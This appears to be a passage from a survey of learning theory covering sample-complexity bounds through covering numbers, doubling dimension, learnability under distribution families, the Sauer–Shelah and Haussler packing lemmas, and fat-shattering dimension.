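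For thresholds under uniform inputs with δ = 0.05, this bound gives 1,696 examples at α = 0.1, compared with 4,794 from the general guarantee. At α = 0.01, it gives 24,323 compared with 663,524. The proof in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* puts the dividing line at 2α/3 instead of 3α/4 and gets a constant of 48 instead of 32.

Benedek and Itai also considered noisy labels. Flipping each label with probability η < 1/2 multiplies differences in risk by 1 − 2η. By the general guarantee, 8 ln(2N(α/2)/δ)/((1 − 2η)²α²) examples are therefore enough to come within distance α of the target.

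The lower bound uses a packing of radius 2α, any member of which may be the target. Fix the n inputs for the moment. The algorithm can receive at most 2ⁿ different sequences of labels, so it can return at most 2ⁿ different rules. By the triangle inequality, each of these rules lies within α of at most one member of the packing. On these inputs, therefore, the algorithm succeeds for at most 2ⁿ of the possible targets. This is true for every draw of the inputs, and their distribution does not depend on the target, so the success probabilities of all the targets add up to at most 2ⁿ. If each of them is at least 1 − δ, then

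(1 − δ) M(2α) ≤ 2ⁿ,

and the bound follows because N(2α) ≤ M(2α). Fixing any random numbers that the algorithm uses extends the argument to randomised algorithms.

If N(ε) is infinite at some radius ε, there are arbitrarily large packings of radius ε, and no sample size is enough for α = ε/2. The class of all measurable subsets of [0,1] is therefore unlearnable under uniform inputs, even if the learner knows the input distribution.

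### The gap between the two bounds

By the theorem, the number of examples needed to learn thresholds at α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 is between 5 and 24,323. By the earlier bound for thresholds, ln(2/δ)/α, 369 are enough.

The lower and upper bounds are each nearly tight for some class. Let H consist of the first 1,024 of the binary-digit sets A₁, A₂, …, which are pairwise 1/2 apart under uniform inputs. Any set other than the target agrees with it on n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so fifteen examples rule out all the others with probability at least 95%. The lower bound is ten examples for every α below 1/4, and the upper bound at α = 0.01 is almost 32,000.

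In other problems the factor 1/α is unavoidable. For every class of VC dimension d ≥ 2, there is a distribution on d points shattered by the class for which even a learner who knows the distribution needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/α examples. This is because most of the probability lies on one point, and the learner has to wait for the other, rare points to appear. Since d points have only 2^d labellings, ln N(α/2) is at most d ln 2, so the upper bound is tight up to a constant factor.

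The covering number counts hypotheses that are far apart without recording how far. The proof of the upper bound assigns every bad member the probability exp(−nα/32), which is realistic only for members whose risk is barely above α. Li and Long, in *Learnability and the Doubling Dimension*, count the members by distance instead. The doubling dimension of H under ρ is the smallest b such that, for every radius r, 2^b balls of radius r/2 are enough to cover any ball of radius r. Li and Long prove that on the order of

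(b + ln(1/δ))/α

examples are enough.

Their algorithm builds a packing of radius α/4 that is also a cover and returns the member with the fewest mistakes. The analysis sorts the bad members into shells, where shell k holds those at distance between 2^k α and 2^(k+1) α from the target. Halving the radius k + 4 times covers the shell with 2^((k+4)b) balls of radius α/8, and each ball contains at most one member of the packing. A member of shell k errs on α/2 or less of the sample with probability at most exp(−2^k αn/8). The probability that some bad member looks good is therefore at most the sum over k of

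2^((k+4)b) · exp(−2^k αn/8).

From one shell to the next, the number of members grows by a factor of 2^b while the exponent in the probability doubles. Once n is a large enough multiple of b/α, the first term dominates the sum.

Thresholds have doubling dimension b = 1, because an interval of thresholds splits into two halves. The bound is therefore of order (1 + ln(1/δ))/α, without the factor ln(1/α) that comes from ln N(α/2). For half-spaces through the origin in p dimensions, with inputs uniform in a ball, Li and Long show that b is at most a constant times p. The resulting sample size matches a known lower bound up to a constant. But for the 1,024 binary-digit sets, b is 10 and the bound still contains the unnecessary factor 1/α.

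The VC dimension does not bound the doubling dimension. For example, with 1,000 equally likely inputs, the class of hypotheses that label exactly one input 1 has VC dimension 1. Any two of these hypotheses disagree on two inputs, so a ball of radius 0.002 contains them all, but a ball of radius 0.001 contains only its centre. Covering the large ball takes 1,000 small ones, so the doubling dimension b is about 10. Li and Long construct classes of any VC dimension d ≥ 2 in which the number of hypotheses crowded together in this way grows like (1/α)^(d/2).

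Li and Long also analyse algorithms that return any hypothesis in H that fits the sample, which is computationally easy for half-spaces. If the VC dimension and the doubling dimension are both at most d, such algorithms need on the order of (d√(ln(1/α)) + ln(1/δ))/α examples. When the VC dimension is infinite, fitting the sample may not work at all.

### Infinite VC dimension and two representatives

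Kulkarni's class of finite sets and the whole interval can label any finite set of inputs in every way, so its VC dimension is infinite and no algorithm can learn it under every distribution.

Under uniform inputs, where {0.5} and [0,1] cover the class, one labelled example is enough. Its label is 1 if the target is the whole interval, and 0 with probability one if the target is a finite set. The lower bound is log₂(0.95 × 2), or about 0.93, which rounds up to the one example needed. The upper bound at α = 0.1 is 1,181 examples.

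A learner who ignores the cover and returns any hypothesis that fits the sample can have the worst possible risk. For example, if the target is [0,1], the set containing only the n sampled inputs fits the sample perfectly but has risk 1 for every n.

When nothing is known about the distribution, learnability, uniform convergence and finite VC dimension are equivalent. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* to show that the equivalence fails under a fixed distribution, where a class can be learnable without uniform convergence. Uniform convergence can even depend on differences of probability zero. If we replace every finite set in the class with {0.5}, only two hypotheses remain, and uniform convergence holds. *Some contributions to fixed-distribution learning theory* (2000) shows that whether uniform convergence holds can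 depend on which set we choose to represent each group of equivalent sets. Such replacements leave the covering numbers unchanged.

### Families of distributions

If the learner knows only that P belongs to some family of distributions, one algorithm and one sample size must work for every P in the family and every target in H. The lower bound applies to each P separately, so H is learnable only if, for every ε, the covering number under P, N(ε, P), has a finite bound that holds for every P in the family. Benedek and Itai conjectured that this condition is also sufficient.

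The conjecture is true at both extremes. For a single distribution it is their theorem. For the family of all distributions, Kulkarni shows that if H shatters d points and P is uniform on them, then

N(ε, P) ≥ exp(2d(1/2 − 2ε)²) for ε ≤ 1/4.

If a class shatters 100 points, then under the uniform distribution on those points, an ε-cover with ε = 0.1 needs at least 66 million members. This minimum size grows exponentially with the number of shattered points, so a single bound on cover size for all distributions requires finite VC dimension, which is sufficient for learning.

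Kulkarni confirmed the conjecture for several families of distributions in between. If a class is learnable for each of k families, it is learnable for their union. The learner runs all k algorithms on the same examples with accuracy α/2 and failure probability δ/2 to get k candidate hypotheses. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, at least one candidate is within α/2 of the target, so the candidates can replace the cover in the proof of the upper bound. A further (32/α) ln(2k/δ) examples are enough to choose among them. For ten families at α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this adds 1,918 examples.

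The conjecture also holds for all mixtures of finitely many distributions P₁, …, P_k. Under each P_i, take a cover of radius α/4 and assign every hypothesis to a representative. Group the hypotheses that share a representative under all k distributions, and choose one hypothesis from each group. Two hypotheses in a group are within α/2 of each other under every P_i, and the distance under a mixture is a weighted average of these k distances. The chosen hypotheses therefore form an α/2-cover under every mixture at once. There are at most N(α/4, P₁)⋯N(α/4, P_k) of them. For thresholds and two distributions without point masses, this product is 400 at α = 0.1, and 2,876 examples are enough.

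Kulkarni's third result concerns the neighbourhood of a known distribution P₀, where inputs come from P₀ except that a fraction of at most λ may come from any other distribution. For every λ > 0, a class is learnable for this family exactly when its VC dimension is finite. To see why, let Q draw from P₀ with probability 1 − λ and from an arbitrary P with probability λ. Distances under Q are at least λ times distances under P, so N(λε, Q) ≥ N(ε, P). A bound on covering numbers that held throughout the neighbourhood would therefore give a bound for all distributions.

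Approximate knowledge of the distribution can still be useful. Learnability requires success for every α > 0, so a class that is not learnable may still be learned for some α. In the class of finite sets with P₀ uniform and λ = 0.01, {0.5} and [0,1] form a cover of radius 0.01 under every distribution in the neighbourhood. About 5,900 examples are enough for α = 0.02, but for sufficiently small α no number of examples is enough.

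These proofs all produce a finite list of candidates that does not depend on which P in the family is the true distribution. In general, each P may have a small cover, but different distributions may need different covers, and the learner does not know which one to use.

### The counterexample

Dudley, Kulkarni and colleagues (1994), in *A Metric Entropy Bound is Not Sufficient for Learnability*, refuted the conjecture. Hopkins and colleagues give a construction that they describe as similar in spirit. An input is an infinite sequence x₁, x₂, … whose entries are 0, 1 or 2. The hypothesis f_i labels an input 1 if x_i = 0 and 0 otherwise. Let

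p_j = 1/log₂(j + 255),

which starts at 1/8 and falls towards zero very slowly. Under the distribution D_i, entry i is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. Every other entry j is 0 with probability p_j, 1 with probability p_j, and 2 otherwise. All entries are independent. The class consists of f₁, f₂, … and the family of D₁, D₂, ….

At each radius ε, the covering numbers have a common bound across all the D_i. Under D_i, every f_j with j ≠ i labels an input 1 with probability p_j, so f_j is almost the constant 0 when j is large. At ε = 0.1, a cover can consist of the 769 hypotheses with p_j ≥ 0.1, f_i itself, and a single f_k with k so large that p_k is negligible, so N(0.1, D_i) ≤ 771 for every i. At other radii the bound is roughly 2^(1/ε).

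Suppose the inputs come from D_i and the target is f_i. Another entry j is an impostor if x_j = x_i in all n examples, which happens with probability p_jⁿ. The learner cannot use the labels to tell an impostor from the true entry. For every n, the sum of p_jⁿ over all j is infinite, because any power of log j grows more slowly than j. Since the entries are independent, there are infinitely many impostors with probability one.

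Hopkins and colleagues turn this into a proof by drawing i at random from 1, …, K with probability proportional to p_iⁿ. A wrong entry j is more likely to fit the labels when p_j is large, and these weights exactly compensate, so all entries that fit are equally likely to be the true one. When K is large enough, at least two entries probably fit, and a learner who must choose among the f_j then picks a wrong one, with risk 1/2 under D_i, at least half the time.

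A learner who may return rules outside H can also ignore, at each new input, the entries that equal 2 there. This strategy fails when the weights are proportional to p_i^(n+1). The entries that fit the labels and are not 2 at the new input are then equally likely to be the true one. Their number grows without limit as K grows, and about half of them are 0 there and half are 1, so the new label is 0 or 1 with nearly equal probability.

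The counterexample depends heavily on the class being infinite. With ten examples, the expected number of impostors reaches one only after about 3 × 10¹⁷ entries. For any fixed number of entries K, a sample size of order ln(K/δ) is enough to eliminate every impostor, but no single sample size is enough for all K, even though the covering numbers stay bounded.

### The search for a characterisation

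Hopkins and colleagues relate learnability to estimating the distances between hypotheses from unlabelled inputs. In the stronger of their two notions, the learner accurately estimates the distance between every pair of hypotheses in some set G and knows which hypotheses G contains. Any fixed hypothesis must belong to G with high probability. In the weaker notion, the learner need not know G. When the covering numbers have a common bound, the stronger notion implies learnability. Learnability implies the weaker notion, and neither implication can be reversed.

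The counterexample satisfies the weaker notion. Under D_i, entry i is 0 half the time and every other entry at most an eighth of the time, so a small sample gives the right distance for any fixed pair of hypotheses. But among infinitely many entries, some always look like entry i in the sample by chance, and the learner cannot tell which estimates are accurate.

A second construction is learnable without satisfying the stronger notion. Its inputs are noisy copies of one unknown K-bit string, in which each bit is flipped with a small probability γ, and each hypothesis reads off one bit. Every hypothesis is almost constant, so a learner can achieve risk γ by predicting the more common label after a few examples. But the distance between two hypotheses depends on whether their bits agree in the unknown string. Identifying a large set of bits for which it is certain whether they agree takes on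 the order of ln K/ln(1/γ) samples.

Lechner and Ben-David (2024), in *Inherent limitations of dimensions for characterizing learnability of distribution classes*, prove that nothing like the VC dimension can characterize learnability under a family of distributions. Such a dimension would be a whole number that is finite exactly when a problem is learnable and that, together with α and δ, bounds the required sample size.

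The construction uses inputs that equal 0 with probability 1 − γ and otherwise come uniformly from an unknown subset of 2K other points, together with a class that contains all labellings. Achieving a risk of γ/8 with probability 6/7 takes at least K examples. The construction combines infinitely many such families, with γ tending to zero and K growing arbitrarily fast. The combined family is still learnable because, for any target risk α, γ is so small in all but finitely many of the families that labelling the point 0 correctly is enough. But the required sample size can grow faster than any chosen function as α shrinks. A whole-number dimension would supply only countably many bounding functions, and for any countable list of functions there is one that eventually outgrows them all, so no such dimension can bound the sample size for every learnable problem.

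Lechner and Ben-David also rule out any characterisation by a countable list of conditions that can be verified from a finite part of the class, as a shattered set verifies that the VC dimension is large. Their results do not rule out a characterisation with a separate condition for each α. Bounds on covering numbers have this form, but the counterexample shows that they are not the right condition.

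### What the distribution is worth in labels

A class of finite VC dimension can be learned without knowing P, so the question is how many labels knowing P would save. In *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi treat a known distribution as the ideal case of unlimited unlabelled data. They recall that Hanneke's 2016 algorithm learns any class of VC dimension d from on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/α labelled examples under every distribution. They also cite Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, who showed in 2013 that knowing P reduces the number of labels by a factor of at most order d.

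Some distributions are easy to learn under even when the learner does not know them. If P puts all its probability on one point, any algorithm that fits the sample needs only one label. Knowing P reduces the number of labels needed only if it changes what the learner does.

Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi show that the largest possible saving in labels occurs for projections. The inputs are strings of K bits, and the hypothesis c_i returns the i-th bit. The VC dimension is log₂ K, rounded down. Under the distribution P_i, the bits are independent, bit i is a fair coin, and every other bit is 1 with a small probability γ. Any two hypotheses other than c_i disagree with probability 2γ(1 − γ), so c_i and any one other hypothesis form a cover of radius 2γ. The Benedek–Itai bound on the number of labels therefore does not depend on K.

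When γ = 0.01, a learner who knows P_i needs only five labels to get risk below 0.02 with probability at least 95%. It returns c_i if c_i fits all five labels, and any other hypothesis if not. If the target is c_i, the learner always returns it. If the target is another hypothesis, the learner wrongly returns c_i with probability 1/32, and otherwise its output has risk below 0.02.

A learner who does not know which P_i is the true one faces the impostors again. A wrong bit agrees with all n labels with probability at least γⁿ, so on average at least about Kγⁿ wrong bits fit the sample. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi prove that for K ≥ 600/γ³, every algorithm with at most

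ln K/(3 ln(1/γ))

labels has risk above 1/16 with probability more than 1/16, for some P_i and some target. For fixed γ, the saving is therefore of order ln K, which matches the upper limit. It grows slowly, however. At γ = 0.01, the theorem rules out ten labels only when K reaches 10⁶⁰.

For the class of all functions on a finite set, knowing P saves almost no labels. Any algorithm that fits the sample can err only on inputs outside it. A learner given P cannot do much better, because flipping the target's labels on all the unseen inputs gives another function in the class and leaves the sample unchanged. Any hypothesis the learner returns is wrong on at least half of the unseen probability for one of these two targets. Any algorithm that fits the sample therefore achieves risk 2α with failure probability 2δ from as many labels as the best algorithm given P needs for risk α with failure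 probability δ.

The VC dimension alone therefore does not determine the saving. Earlier work by Ben-David, Lu and Pál had found a saving of at most a constant factor for classes of VC dimension 1, and for distributions whose covers are as large as the VC dimension allows. For half-spaces in K dimensions, and for conjunctions, disjunctions and parities of K bits, all of which have VC dimension of order K, Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi showed only that the largest saving lies between a constant and order K. They also left the agnostic case open.

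## Covers when the input distribution is unknown

If the class has finite VC dimension, a learner who does not know the input distribution can build a cover from unlabelled inputs and then run ERM over the cover on separate labelled examples.

### One hypothesis for each labelling

Draw m unlabelled inputs. For each labelling that H produces on them, keep one arbitrary hypothesis that produces it. Every h in H then agrees with one of the kept hypotheses on all m inputs. Alon and colleagues used this construction in their 2019 paper on private learning, and credit an essentially identical one to Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer.

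For thresholds, m distinct inputs divide [0,1] into m + 1 gaps, and the construction keeps one threshold from each gap. Two thresholds in the same gap disagree only on inputs inside it, so their distance is at most the probability of the gap. If the inputs are uniform, a given gap is longer than ε with probability (1 − ε)^m. By the union bound, the kept thresholds form an ε-cover with probability at least 1 − (m + 1)(1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.05 and a probability of 95%, 158 inputs are enough. The same number works for every distribution without point masses, because replacing each input by its percentile makes the distribution uniform. The learner keeps 159 thresholds, but ten would be enough if the distribution were known.

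The construction can fail when the VC dimension is infinite. Kulkarni's class, for example, contains the finite subsets of [0,1] and [0,1] itself. The learner may keep the set of the m sampled inputs instead of [0,1]. If the inputs are uniform, every set the learner keeps is then at distance 1 from [0,1], no matter how large m is.

### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

The number of hypotheses kept is the number of labellings, which could be as large as 2^m. The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that it is far smaller when d is finite. A class of VC dimension d produces at most

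C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d) ≤ (em/d)^d

labellings of m ≥ d inputs, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m inputs. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published the lemma independently in 1972, slightly after Vapnik and Chervonenkis.

The usual short proof shows a stronger result, that any finite collection of labellings shatters at least as many sets of inputs as it has members, counting the empty set. A single labelling shatters the empty set. If there are two or more, pick an input x on which some of them differ, and split the collection by whether they label x with 0 or 1. By induction, each part shatters at least as many sets as it has members, and none of these sets contains x. If both parts shatter the same set A, the full collection shatters both A and A with x added, so it shatters at least as many sets as the two parts' totals added together. Since H shatters no set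 of more than d inputs, the number of labellings is at most the number of sets of d or fewer inputs.

Intervals have d = 2. On m = 100 inputs, the lemma allows at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 labellings, and intervals produce exactly that many. The simpler bound (em/d)^d gives 18,473, and there are about 10³⁰ possible labellings in total.

### Why the representatives are close

The distance between two hypotheses is the probability that they disagree on a random input. The construction can fail only if some pair of hypotheses more than ε apart agrees on all m sampled inputs. For a fixed pair, the chance of this is at most (1 − ε)^m. But there are infinitely many pairs, and the learner's choice of representatives depends on the sample, so the proof has to bound the probability that this happens for any pair.

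Vapnik and Chervonenkis did this with a second, imaginary sample of m inputs, called a ghost sample. Suppose the first sample fails, meaning that some region of probability above ε contains none of its points. The ghost sample is independent of the first, so the expected number of ghost points in that region is more than εm. If m ≥ 8/ε, Chebyshev's inequality implies that the region contains at least εm/2 ghost points with probability at least 1/2. The probability of failure is therefore at most twice the probability of the event B that some region contains no point of the first sample and at least εm/2 points of the ghost sample.

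Now we pair the i-th input of one sample with the i-th input of the other and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. Swapping leaves the joint distribution of the samples unchanged, so we can fix the 2m inputs and treat only the coins as random. If a region contains k of these inputs, all k land in the ghost sample with probability at most 2^(−k), and event B requires k ≥ εm/2.

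Once the 2m inputs are fixed, all that matters about a region is which of them it contains. The labellings that the two hypotheses produce determine this, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma there are at most (2em/d)^(2d) pairs of labellings. The union bound is now finite:

P(failure) ≤ 2 (2em/d)^(2d) · 2^(−εm/2).

The first factor grows only polynomially in m and the second shrinks exponentially, so a number of inputs of order

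(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε

makes the kept hypotheses an ε-cover with probability at least 1 − δ. In the language of computational geometry, the inputs form an ε-net for the regions of disagreement.

For intervals with ε = δ = 0.05, the bound requires 2,223 unlabelled inputs, and the resulting cover has 2,471,977 members. Rounding the end points gave a cover with 191 members when the inputs were known to be uniform. By the earlier guarantee, ERM over the larger cover needs only about twice as many labelled examples to reach an excess risk of 0.1 (14,728 against 7,153). There is a further 5% chance that the larger collection is not a cover. The general bound is also loose for simple classes. For thresholds it requires 1,230 inputs, while the direct argument needed 158.

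### Why not 1/ε²

The more obvious plan is to estimate the distance between every pair of hypotheses from the sample and use the estimates to choose a cover. This takes on the order of d/ε² inputs, because estimating a frequency to within ε takes about 1/ε² observations.

The construction does not have to estimate the distance between two hypotheses. It only has to detect that they differ when the distance exceeds ε, and one sampled input on which they disagree is enough. For one pair at distance 0.05, 59 inputs reveal a disagreement with probability 95%, while Hoeffding's inequality needs 738 to guarantee an estimate of the distance to within 0.05 at the same confidence. With 0.005 in place of 0.05, the numbers are 598 and 73,778. The realisable guarantee for finite classes needs fewer samples than the agnostic one for the same reason.

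The saving applies only to the unlabelled inputs. Alon and colleagues were interested in it because in their setting the unlabelled inputs are public and the labelled examples are private.

### Haussler's lemma

Substituting the required m into the Sauer–Shelah bound shows that under every distribution there is a cover of size at most about ((C/ε) ln(1/ε))^d, where C is a constant. The logarithm in the base turns out to be unnecessary. David Haussler proved in 1995 that every class of VC dimension d satisfies, for every input distribution,

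N(ε) ≤ M(ε) ≤ e(d + 1)(2e/ε)^d.

Since e(d + 1) ≤ (2e)^d, this gives N(ε) ≤ (4e²/ε)^d, the form that appears in *On weak ε-nets and the Radon number* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2017). The bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs, and the power of 1/ε cannot be lowered because intervals under uniform inputs need on the order of 1/ε² representatives. The lemma guarantees only that a small cover exists, and finding it may still require knowing the distances.

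Richard Dudley proved the version with the extra logarithm in 1978, and Moran and Yehudayoff give a proof of that kind in a few lines. Take a packing of M hypotheses, pairwise more than ε apart, and draw m ≥ 2 ln M/ε inputs. A given pair agrees on all m inputs with probability at most exp(−εm) ≤ 1/M². There are fewer than M²/2 pairs, so on some sample all M hypotheses produce different labellings. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, M ≤ (em/d)^d. Since m grows only with the logarithm of M, this inequality fails once M is large. For d = 2 and ε = 0.05, it limits M to about 510,000, compared with 96,411 from Haussler's bound.

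Removing the logarithm was harder. Bernard Chazelle simplified Haussler's argument, but the simplified version kept a step that Jiří Matoušek said "looks like a magician's trick". *A Note on the Size-Sensitive Packing Lemma* (Mustafa, 2015) isolates the central inequality, which is that the expected number of labellings a packing produces on a random sample of about 4d/ε inputs is at least half the number of its members. The paper then uses this inequality to sharpen the bound for packings whose members all have small probability. For intervals of probability at most κ, the bound is of order κ/ε² instead of 1/ε².

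*When are epsilon-nets small?* (Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy, 2017; journal version 2020) replaced the trick with the fact that the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which predicts the label of a new input from n labelled ones, has expected error at most d/(n + 1) in the realisable case. The algorithm lists the labellings that H produces on all n + 1 inputs and joins two of them by an edge if they differ at exactly one input. It also assigns each edge a direction. When the n known labels leave both labels possible for the new input, the two candidate labellings form an edge, and the algorithm predicts the labelling that the edge points to. The directions can always be chosen so that at most d edges lead away from any labelling. The prediction is therefore wrong for at most d of the n + 1 choices of which input is the new one, and all choices are equally likely.

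Now let n = 2d/(εδ). By Markov's inequality, the algorithm's output is within ε/2 of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. Take a packing of M hypotheses as possible targets. As in Benedek and Itai's lower bound on labelled examples, the algorithm can succeed for at most as many targets as there are labellings of the n inputs, which is at most (en/d)^d. Averaging over samples gives

(1 − δ)M ≤ (2e/(εδ))^d,

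and δ = d/(d + 1) yields Haussler's bound. Here the existence of a good learner limits the size of the packing. Any deterministic learner can take the place of the one-inclusion algorithm. Returning an arbitrary hypothesis that fits the sample needs an extra factor of ln(1/ε) in n, and Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy point out that this leads back to Dudley's bound.

### A large shattered set forces a large cover

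Kulkarni's bound for shattered sets already rules out a version of Haussler's lemma for classes of infinite VC dimension. A direct count gives a stronger bound. Suppose H shatters d inputs and the distribution is uniform on them. A representative at distance at most ε from a labelling differs from it on at most εd inputs. For ε < 1/2, at most 2^(h(ε)d) labellings are that close to a given one, where

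h(ε) = ε log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log₂(1/(1 − ε))

is the binary entropy. All 2^d labellings need a representative, so N(ε) ≥ 2^((1 − h(ε))d). Coregliano and Malliaris (2025), in *A packing lemma for VCN_k-dimension and learning high-dimensional data*, use this count. For 100 shattered inputs and ε = 0.1 it gives about 10¹⁶ representatives, compared with the 66 million from Kulkarni's bound, and it covers every radius below 1/2 instead of only those below 1/4.

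A uniform bound on cover size at one radius therefore implies a uniform bound at every other radius. For example, if 1,000 representatives suffice at radius 0.1 under every distribution, then the VC dimension d is at most 18, and Haussler's lemma bounds the cover size at every smaller radius.

Some classes have a bound on cover size that holds for a restricted family of distributions but not for all distributions. Convex sets in the plane shatter any number of points on a circle, so no bound holds for all distributions on the plane. Coregliano and Malliaris show that one bound does hold for all distributions in which the two coordinates of each input are independent draws from the same distribution on the line. The relevant quantity in their setting is the VC dimension that remains after fixing all coordinates but one. For convex sets it is 2, because a line meets a convex set in an interval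 and intervals have VC dimension 2.

### Covering the class only on the sample

Even when the learner has no unlabelled inputs, the proof of a guarantee can use a cover of the class on the sample alone, as in Kakade's definition. Such an empirical cover depends on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to its members directly. To avoid this problem, the proof introduces a ghost sample of n further examples, on which h has average loss R̂′(h). If nt² ≥ 2 and some h has |R̂(h) − R(h)| > t, then with probability at least 1/2 the averages R̂(h) and R̂′(h) differ by more than t/2. This difference depends only on the 2n examples, not on the unknown risk R(h).

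Fix these 2n examples and choose a cover of the losses on them, with radius t/8 in the average absolute distance. Which examples belong to the real sample and which to the ghost sample is still undecided, since coin tosses can swap the members of each pair. The cover does not depend on the coins, so it is fixed in advance of the only randomness left. Replacing h by its representative changes R̂′(h) − R̂(h) by at most t/4, and Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the coins, bounds the chance that the difference for a given representative exceeds the remaining t/4. The union bound gives

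P( some h in H has |R̂(h) − R(h)| > t ) ≤ 4 N₁(t/8, 2n) exp(−nt²/32),

where N₁(t/8, 2n) is the largest size that such a cover needs for any 2n examples. The right-hand side tends to zero whenever the logarithm of N₁ grows more slowly than n.

For classifiers, Haussler's lemma bounds the covering number under every distribution, including the uniform distribution on the 2n sampled inputs. Hence N₁(t/8, 2n) ≤ (32e²/t)^d. This bound does not grow with n, unlike the bound (2en/d)^d from counting labellings.

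*Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions* (Bartlett and Long, 2023), a corrected version of a 1998 paper, turns the same idea into an algorithm. The algorithm receives labelled examples and one unlabelled input, builds a cover of the class on all these inputs, and splits the inputs into two halves. It picks the member of the cover with the lowest error on the first half and uses it to predict on the second.

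The mistake they corrected shows how easy it is to overlook, in a proof, a choice made after seeing the data. Another of their algorithms predicted a real number f(x) for a new input x by binary search, asking at each step whether f(x) lies above some level r. Their error bound for each answer held for a level fixed before sampling, but the search chose its later levels based on x. The corrected algorithm asks about every level on a fixed grid and returns the proportion of answers that are yes.

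### Fat-shattering dimension

For functions with real values, the number of distinct lists of values on a sample is usually infinite, so the Sauer–Shelah lemma has nothing to count. Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire introduced a replacement for the VC dimension in 1994 that ignores differences below a chosen scale γ > 0. A class fat-shatters the inputs x₁, …, x_k at scale γ if there are levels r₁, …, r_k such that, for every way of marking each input high or low, some f in the class satisfies

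f(x_i) ≥ r_i + γ/2 where x_i is high, and f(x_i) ≤ r_i − γ/2 where x_i is low.

The levels are the same for all 2^k markings, but f may depend on the marking. The fat-shattering dimension fat(γ) is the largest such k. Some authors, including Bartlett and Long, write γ in place of γ/2, so scales can differ by a factor of two between papers. For functions with values 0 and 1 and any γ up to 1, fat(γ) is the VC dimension.

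The functions on [0,1] with Lipschitz constant 1 show why the scale matters. If the class fat-shatters two inputs at scale γ, then between them one function must fall by at least γ more than the levels do, and another must rise by at least γ more than the levels do. Whichever way the levels differ, one of these functions must change by at least γ, so the inputs must be at least γ apart. Inputs spaced exactly γ apart can be fat-shattered, so fat(0.1) = 11 and fat(0.01) = 101. The dimension is finite at every scale but grows without bound as γ shrinks.

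### From a multiple of γ to γ/2

A finite value of fat(γ) cannot guarantee a cover finer than γ/2. Consider all functions on n points with values strictly between 0 and γ. No two values differ by γ, so fat(γ) = 0, and the constant function γ/2 covers the class at radius γ/2. Below that radius, the size of the smallest cover grows exponentially with n. A function whose value at each point is set near 0 or near γ by a coin toss lies, on average, about γ/2 from any fixed representative. For γ = 0.1 and radius 0.02, Hoeffding's inequality shows that a representative can be within the radius of only about a fraction exp(−0.18n) of these functions, so at 100 points a cover needs at least about 66 million members.

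Researchers took almost thirty years to reduce the radius to γ/2. Alon, Ben-David, Cesa-Bianchi and Haussler obtained the first general bound in 1997, at radius 2γ. In the same year, Bartlett, Kulkarni and Posner removed the dependence on n, but used a weaker distance and a larger multiple of γ. Bartlett and Long brought the radius close to γ in 1998. Mendelson and Vershynin found the best form of the bound at a constant multiple of γ in 2003, and Rudelson and Vershynin improved the sup-distance bound in 2006. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues reached γ/2 in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026), and Alon and colleagues then reached it that October in their work on uniform convergence.

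The table gives each metric entropy bound up to a constant factor, for functions on n points with values in [−1, 1]. F is fat(γ), C is a constant, τ is any number between 0 and 1 that the user adds to the radius, and β is any exponent between 0 and 1.

| Year | Distance on the n points | Radius | Metric entropy | Grows with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Largest difference | 2γ | F ln(en/γ) ln(en/(Fγ)) | Yes |
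| 1997 | Average absolute | Cγ | F ln²(e/γ) | No |
| 1998 | Average absolute | γ + τ | F ln(1/τ) ln²(en) | Yes |
| 2003 | Root-mean-square | Cγ | F ln(e/γ) | No |
| 2006 | Largest difference | Cγ/β | F ln(en/(Fγ)) ln^β(en/F) | Yes |
| 2026 | Largest difference | γ/2 + τ | F ln(1/τ) ln²(en) | Yes |
| 2026 | Root-mean-square | γ/2 + τ | F ln³(e/τ) | No |

Under the largest difference, metric entropy grows with n even for thresholds. Aiyer and colleagues worked out how fast it can grow. Let γ* be the smallest scale above which the fat-shattering dimension is finite. At radii below γ*/2, the metric entropy grows in proportion to n. Between γ*/2 and 2γ* it is at most of order ln² n, and above 2γ* it is at most of order ln n. The 1997 paper had left open whether ln² n could be improved to ln n. This improvement holds above 2γ*, but below γ* some classes need almost ln² n. The question is still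 open between γ* and 2γ*.

Most of the earlier proofs bounded a packing and then turned it into a cover. That step kept them from reaching γ/2, because a largest family of disjoint balls of radius r gives a cover only at radius 2r. Both 2026 papers build the cover directly.

The October construction starts from the zero function and improves its representatives in rounds. Suppose a representative g is within γ/2 + s of f at almost every point. Mark a point "up" if f exceeds g there by at least γ/2, "down" if f is below g by at least γ/2, and leave it unmarked otherwise. Moving g by s/2 in the marked direction reduces the error at marked points to at most γ/2 + s/2. At unmarked points the error was below γ/2, so it stays below γ/2 + s/2 after a move of s/2 in either direction. For example, if γ = 0.2, g = 0.5 and f = 0.75, the error is 0.25, so s = 0.15. Moving g up by 0.075 reduces the error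 to 0.175, which halves the excess over γ/2. After about log₂(1/τ) rounds, the excess is down to τ.

Different functions near the same g need different moves, so each round replaces g with a list of moved copies. The list can be short because the patterns of marks form a class of VC dimension at most fat(γ). If this class shattered a set of points, the original class would fat-shatter the same points, with the values of g as the levels r_i.

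### Classes of partly undefined functions

The patterns of marks leave some points blank, so Haussler's lemma does not apply to them. They belong to a partial class, whose members label each input 0 or 1 or leave it undefined. Such a class shatters a set if, for every labelling of the set, some member defined on the whole set produces that labelling. For example, linear classifiers with a margin form a partial class when the label is undefined wherever w·x is within the margin of zero. If inputs and parameter vectors have length at most 1, the VC dimension of this class is of the order of one over the squared margin, however many input variables there are.

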